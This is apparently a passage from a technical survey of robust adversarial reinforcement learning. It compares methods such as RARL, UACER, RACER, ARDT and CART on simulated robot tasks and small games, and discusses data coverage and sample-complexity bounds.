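The adversary can also take part in training. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed on chosen parts of their bodies, such as both feet of a walker. Their method, RARL, alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed policy. They trained 50 policies from different random starts on each of five tasks. On four tasks, RARL earned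 a higher average reward than the same algorithm trained without an adversary, even when no adversary pushed the robots during testing. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was easy for both methods.

Pinto and colleagues warned that a learner can overfit to a fixed adversary, and that an adversary with too much force makes learning unstable or the task impossible. Much of the later work tries to fix these problems. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries and updates only the few that hurt the learner most. It tests each policy with no disturbance, with random noise, and against an adversary trained to minimise that policy's reward. RARL's single adversary protected fairly well against random noise, and the group's advantage appeared against the trained adversary, so a test with noise alone would not have shown it.

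Researchers disagree about how fast the adversary should learn. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that training reaches the most robust policy if the adversary learns much faster than the learner, because the adversary is then always close to a best response. The average exploitability of the learner's past policies comes within δ of the minimum after a number of updates polynomial in 1/δ. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough to search completely, the learner was least exploitable when the adversary computed an exact best response before each update. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained new attackers against the final policies in simulated sumo wrestling. The attackers did worse against the policy trained with a faster adversary than against policies from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious play, in which each side trains against the other's past behaviour.

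But *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes unstable training in RARL to adversaries that converge faster than the learner and push too hard. This is compatible with the proof, because the theorem requires the starting states to cover the situations that matter, and a walker that always starts upright and falls within a second collects little data on anything except falling.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues address the instability in two papers. One, *UACER* (2025), gives each player five value networks instead of the usual two. Each player plans with the average of its five estimates plus a multiple of their spread, and the multiple falls from 1 to about 0.19 during training. Each player is therefore optimistic about its own value, as in Nash-VI. This version outperformed three pessimistic versions on all four tasks. However, the spread of five networks is not a proven error margin, so UACER has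 no certificate.

The second paper, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), introduces RACER. It penalises the adversary when the robot is already in a dangerous state, such as when its torso is low, and discourages large disagreements between the learner's two value networks. On a running task, an adversary that eased off in dangerous states worked better than one that pushed harder there or ignored the danger. The adversary's penalty means the training game is no longer zero-sum, so its equilibrium need not be the robust policy of the original game. The final test removes that penalty.

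Both papers train each method from five random starts, freeze the learned policy and train a new adversary against it. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation. Each episode has 500 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 per step.

| Method | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | Hopper-Hop | Hopper-Stand | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 | 107 ± 183 | 14 ± 16 | 153 ± 112 | 498 ± 1 |
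| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 227 ± 54 | 0 | 15 ± 14 | 135 ± 215 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 193 ± 14 | 0 | 10 ± 10 | 144 ± 71 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 | 111 ± 189 | 9 ± 8 | 145 ± 196 | 498 ± 1 |
| UACER | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 | 335 ± 7 | 97 ± 17 | – | – |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 | – | – | 190 ± 191 | 499 ± 0.3 |

MixedNE-LD adds noise to the training updates, CAT strengthens the adversary on a schedule, and QARL starts with a partly random adversary that becomes more rational.

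The UACER paper labels the second number in each cell a standard error, but the RACER paper reports the same baseline numbers as standard deviations. They must be standard deviations, because five non-negative returns that average 107 cannot have a standard error of 183.

On this reading, UACER's lead over the best baseline is at least 2.6 standard errors on three tasks and less than one on Cheetah-Run. The lead of RACER, the newer method, is below 1.5 standard errors on every task. RACER also scored lower than UACER on the two tasks they share, and its paper does not compare against UACER. All these scores are upper estimates, so part of any lead could come from a weaker test adversary.

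The training budget was 1,000 episodes per player. The theorem for Nash-VI requires 3.78 million episodes in a game with only 20 states. Neural networks can learn from fewer episodes because they generalize to similar states, but no theorem guarantees the result.

Ding describes Nash-DQN, a neural-network method for finding equilibria in two-player contests, and a version that adds an exploiter. The experiments use six video games, five of them from Atari. Ding argues that methods developed for poker learn slowly here because they treat the whole game as one large table of strategies.

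### Learning from recorded games

A Decision Transformer is a sequence model that learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the history and the total reward that followed. At test time, one specifies a high reward and plays the action the model predicts. In a two-player game, the records with high rewards may only be those in which the opponent played badly. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (ARDT; Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces each recorded total, before training, with an estimate of what the learner would get if the opponent chose the most damaging reply in the data and the learner then played well. It estimates this minimum with a regression that penalises overestimates 99 times as heavily as underestimates.

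They first tested ARDT on three small games, each with 100,000 recorded plays in which both players chose at random. The data contained every possible sequence. Against an optimal adversary, ARDT earned the game value in all three games. The ordinary Decision Transformer did not. ESPER, a variant that uses average rewards, did so in only one game, where the robust action also had the best average.

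The second test was Connect Four, with a million recorded moves per dataset. A program that can solve the game provided players of different skill levels. A "30% optimal" player makes the best move 30% of the time and a random move otherwise. The table shows the first player's average result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, when the training data mixed games between weak players with games between 90% optimal players.

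| Method | Opponent 30% optimal | 50% optimal | 70% optimal | 100% optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.18 | −0.28 | −0.57 | −1 |
| ESPER | 0.44 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.98 |
| ARDT | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −1 |

ARDT did best against the three imperfect opponents, but it lost every game to the perfect one. The first player can always win Connect Four, so the game value is 1, and ARDT's exploitability is 2, the largest possible. Its score of 0.55 against a weak opponent did not show this, and for most games nobody has a perfect opponent to test with.

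The third test used three simulated robots whose movements an adversary could disturb. Each dataset had 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with about 1%, 9% or 50% of the data from partly random play. The score is the lowest average return against eight adversaries. ARDT had the best score on five of the nine datasets, ESPER on three and the Decision Transformer on one. On the Hopper data with the least randomness, ARDT scored 478, the Decision Transformer 112 and ESPER 67. When all three models also received the adversary's past actions as input, ARDT led on only three datasets. The eight adversaries came from earlier online training and did not train against the policies under test, so the scores probably overestimate worst-case return by more than they would if new adversaries were trained against each fixed policy. The researchers also chose the best target reward for each method after seeing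 the results.

ARDT assumes that the next state does not depend on chance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example game in which two actions are always worth 8 and the value of a third depends on the opponent's reply and on chance. One reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 15 with probability 0.1, for an average of 6. The other reply always leads to the state worth 15. ARDT takes the most favourable outcome of each random move, so it values the third action at 15 and chooses it. The newer method, CART, averages over the random moves first, so it values the third action at 6 and chooses one of the other two.

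CART had the highest average return against an optimal adversary across five such games. Each game's dataset had 100,000 random plays that covered the whole game, so missing data did not cause ARDT's errors.

### Does any experiment test the coverage theory?

Coverage theory predicts failure when the data lack an opponent reply that the learner needs to know about. In that case ARDT should overvalue some actions, because it takes the minimum only over replies in the data. When the small game's data lack (a2, b1), the only recorded reply to a2 is b2, so ARDT would value a2 at 0.75 and a1 at 0.25. It would choose a2, whose worst-case value is 0, whereas the pessimistic PNVI keeps a1. Tang, Marques and colleagues say they left pessimism out because its strength is hard to tune.

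None of their experiments tests this prediction. The small games have complete data. In Connect Four, they set the recorded opponent's skill to 10%, 30% or 50%, but weaker opponents play more random moves, so the variety of replies falls as skill rises. ARDT beat the Decision Transformer most clearly when the test opponent was stronger than the recorded one, which fits the theory only loosely.

The losses to the perfect opponent also don't show whether the data or the learning was inadequate. If each position has seven legal moves and one best move, a 90% optimal player makes the best move 91% of the time. Two such players each make ten best moves in a row in about one game in six. Perfect play by both sides was therefore common in the stronger half of the data, and all three methods still lost. This is consistent with coverage theory, which requires data on the best policy against every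 opponent, but a model that learned poorly from adequate data would also have lost.

The robot experiments vary the share of random play while keeping the dataset the same size. More randomness adds variety but leaves fewer records of good play. From the least to the most random dataset, ARDT's score rose from 1,509 to 1,595 to 1,766 on Halfcheetah, but went from 478 to 482 to 332 on Hopper.

The closest test is in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, which measures exploitability at several dataset sizes in two grid games. A learner that copied the recorded players was less exploitable in the game whose data covered more states. However, the games also differ in whether the equilibrium involves randomising, and the learner never saw rewards. The RTZ-VI-LCB experiments in the previous section varied the amount of data but used random games that did not isolate the effect of coverage.

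No published experiment seems to have removed a single needed reply from the data for one game while keeping the number of records fixed. This would be easy with the small games of Tang, Marques and colleagues, since their worst-case value is known exactly. Each model would also have to be trained for long enough, because one that stopped too early could look as if it lacked data. For one-step games with private information, Liu, Chen and colleagues prove an error bound with one part that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of records n and another that shrinks as 1/√T with the number of training rounds T.

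### Adversaries with limited control

The robots' adversaries could apply only a limited force, and a limited adversary can also reduce the data a learner needs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, study a learner whose chosen action goes through with probability 1 − ρ. Otherwise an adversary picks a different action from the learner's own list. If Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after action a in state s, the best robust value is:

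V(s) = (1 − ρ)·max over a of Q(s, a) + ρ·min over b of Q(s, b)

With ρ = 0.2 and two actions worth 1 and 0, the state is worth 0.8. The best policy never needs to randomise, though in a general game it may need to.

The ARRLC algorithm trains in a simulation where the adversary takes over with probability ρ. Like Nash-VI, it computes an upper and a lower value whose difference bounds the policy's exploitability, so it doesn't need a separately trained test adversary. The outcome of each step depends only on the action carried out, so the learner needs one table entry for each state and action instead of one for each state and pair of actions. ARRLC needs about SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε episodes. For the 20-state game with three actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, this is 1.26 million episodes, a third of Nash-VI's 3.78 million. With 100 actions, it would need a hundredth as many episodes as Nash-VI.

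The bound does not depend on ρ, so the saving does not come from a small ρ. Liu, Liu and colleagues call the bound optimal because it matches the lower bound for ρ = 0, the ordinary one-player problem. At ρ = 1 the adversary makes every move, so all policies are equally good and the learner needs no data. In a one-step problem, a wrong choice lowers the expected reward by only 1 − ρ times the difference between the two actions, so the data needed falls in proportion to (1 − ρ)², to a quarter at ρ = 0.5. In this model, the learner therefore needs the most data when the adversary is weakest, and the theorem doesn't capture the decline as ρ rises.

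In the model of Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, a weaker adversary makes learning easier. The opponent normally follows a known, harmless policy, and an attacker controls it with probability q at each step. They prove that the attack cannot lower the learner's value by more than 2q/(1 − γ)² in a discounted game. The best response to the harmless policy therefore guarantees the learner a value within that amount of the game value, because the attacker can always behave harmlessly and so the game value cannot exceed what the best response earns without an attack. If γ = 0.9, the total reward is at most 10, and with q = 0.005 the limit on the loss is 1. The learner then only has to solve a one-player problem and needs no data on attacks. With q = 0.05 the limit is 10, the whole range of rewards, and the learner has to prepare for the attacker.
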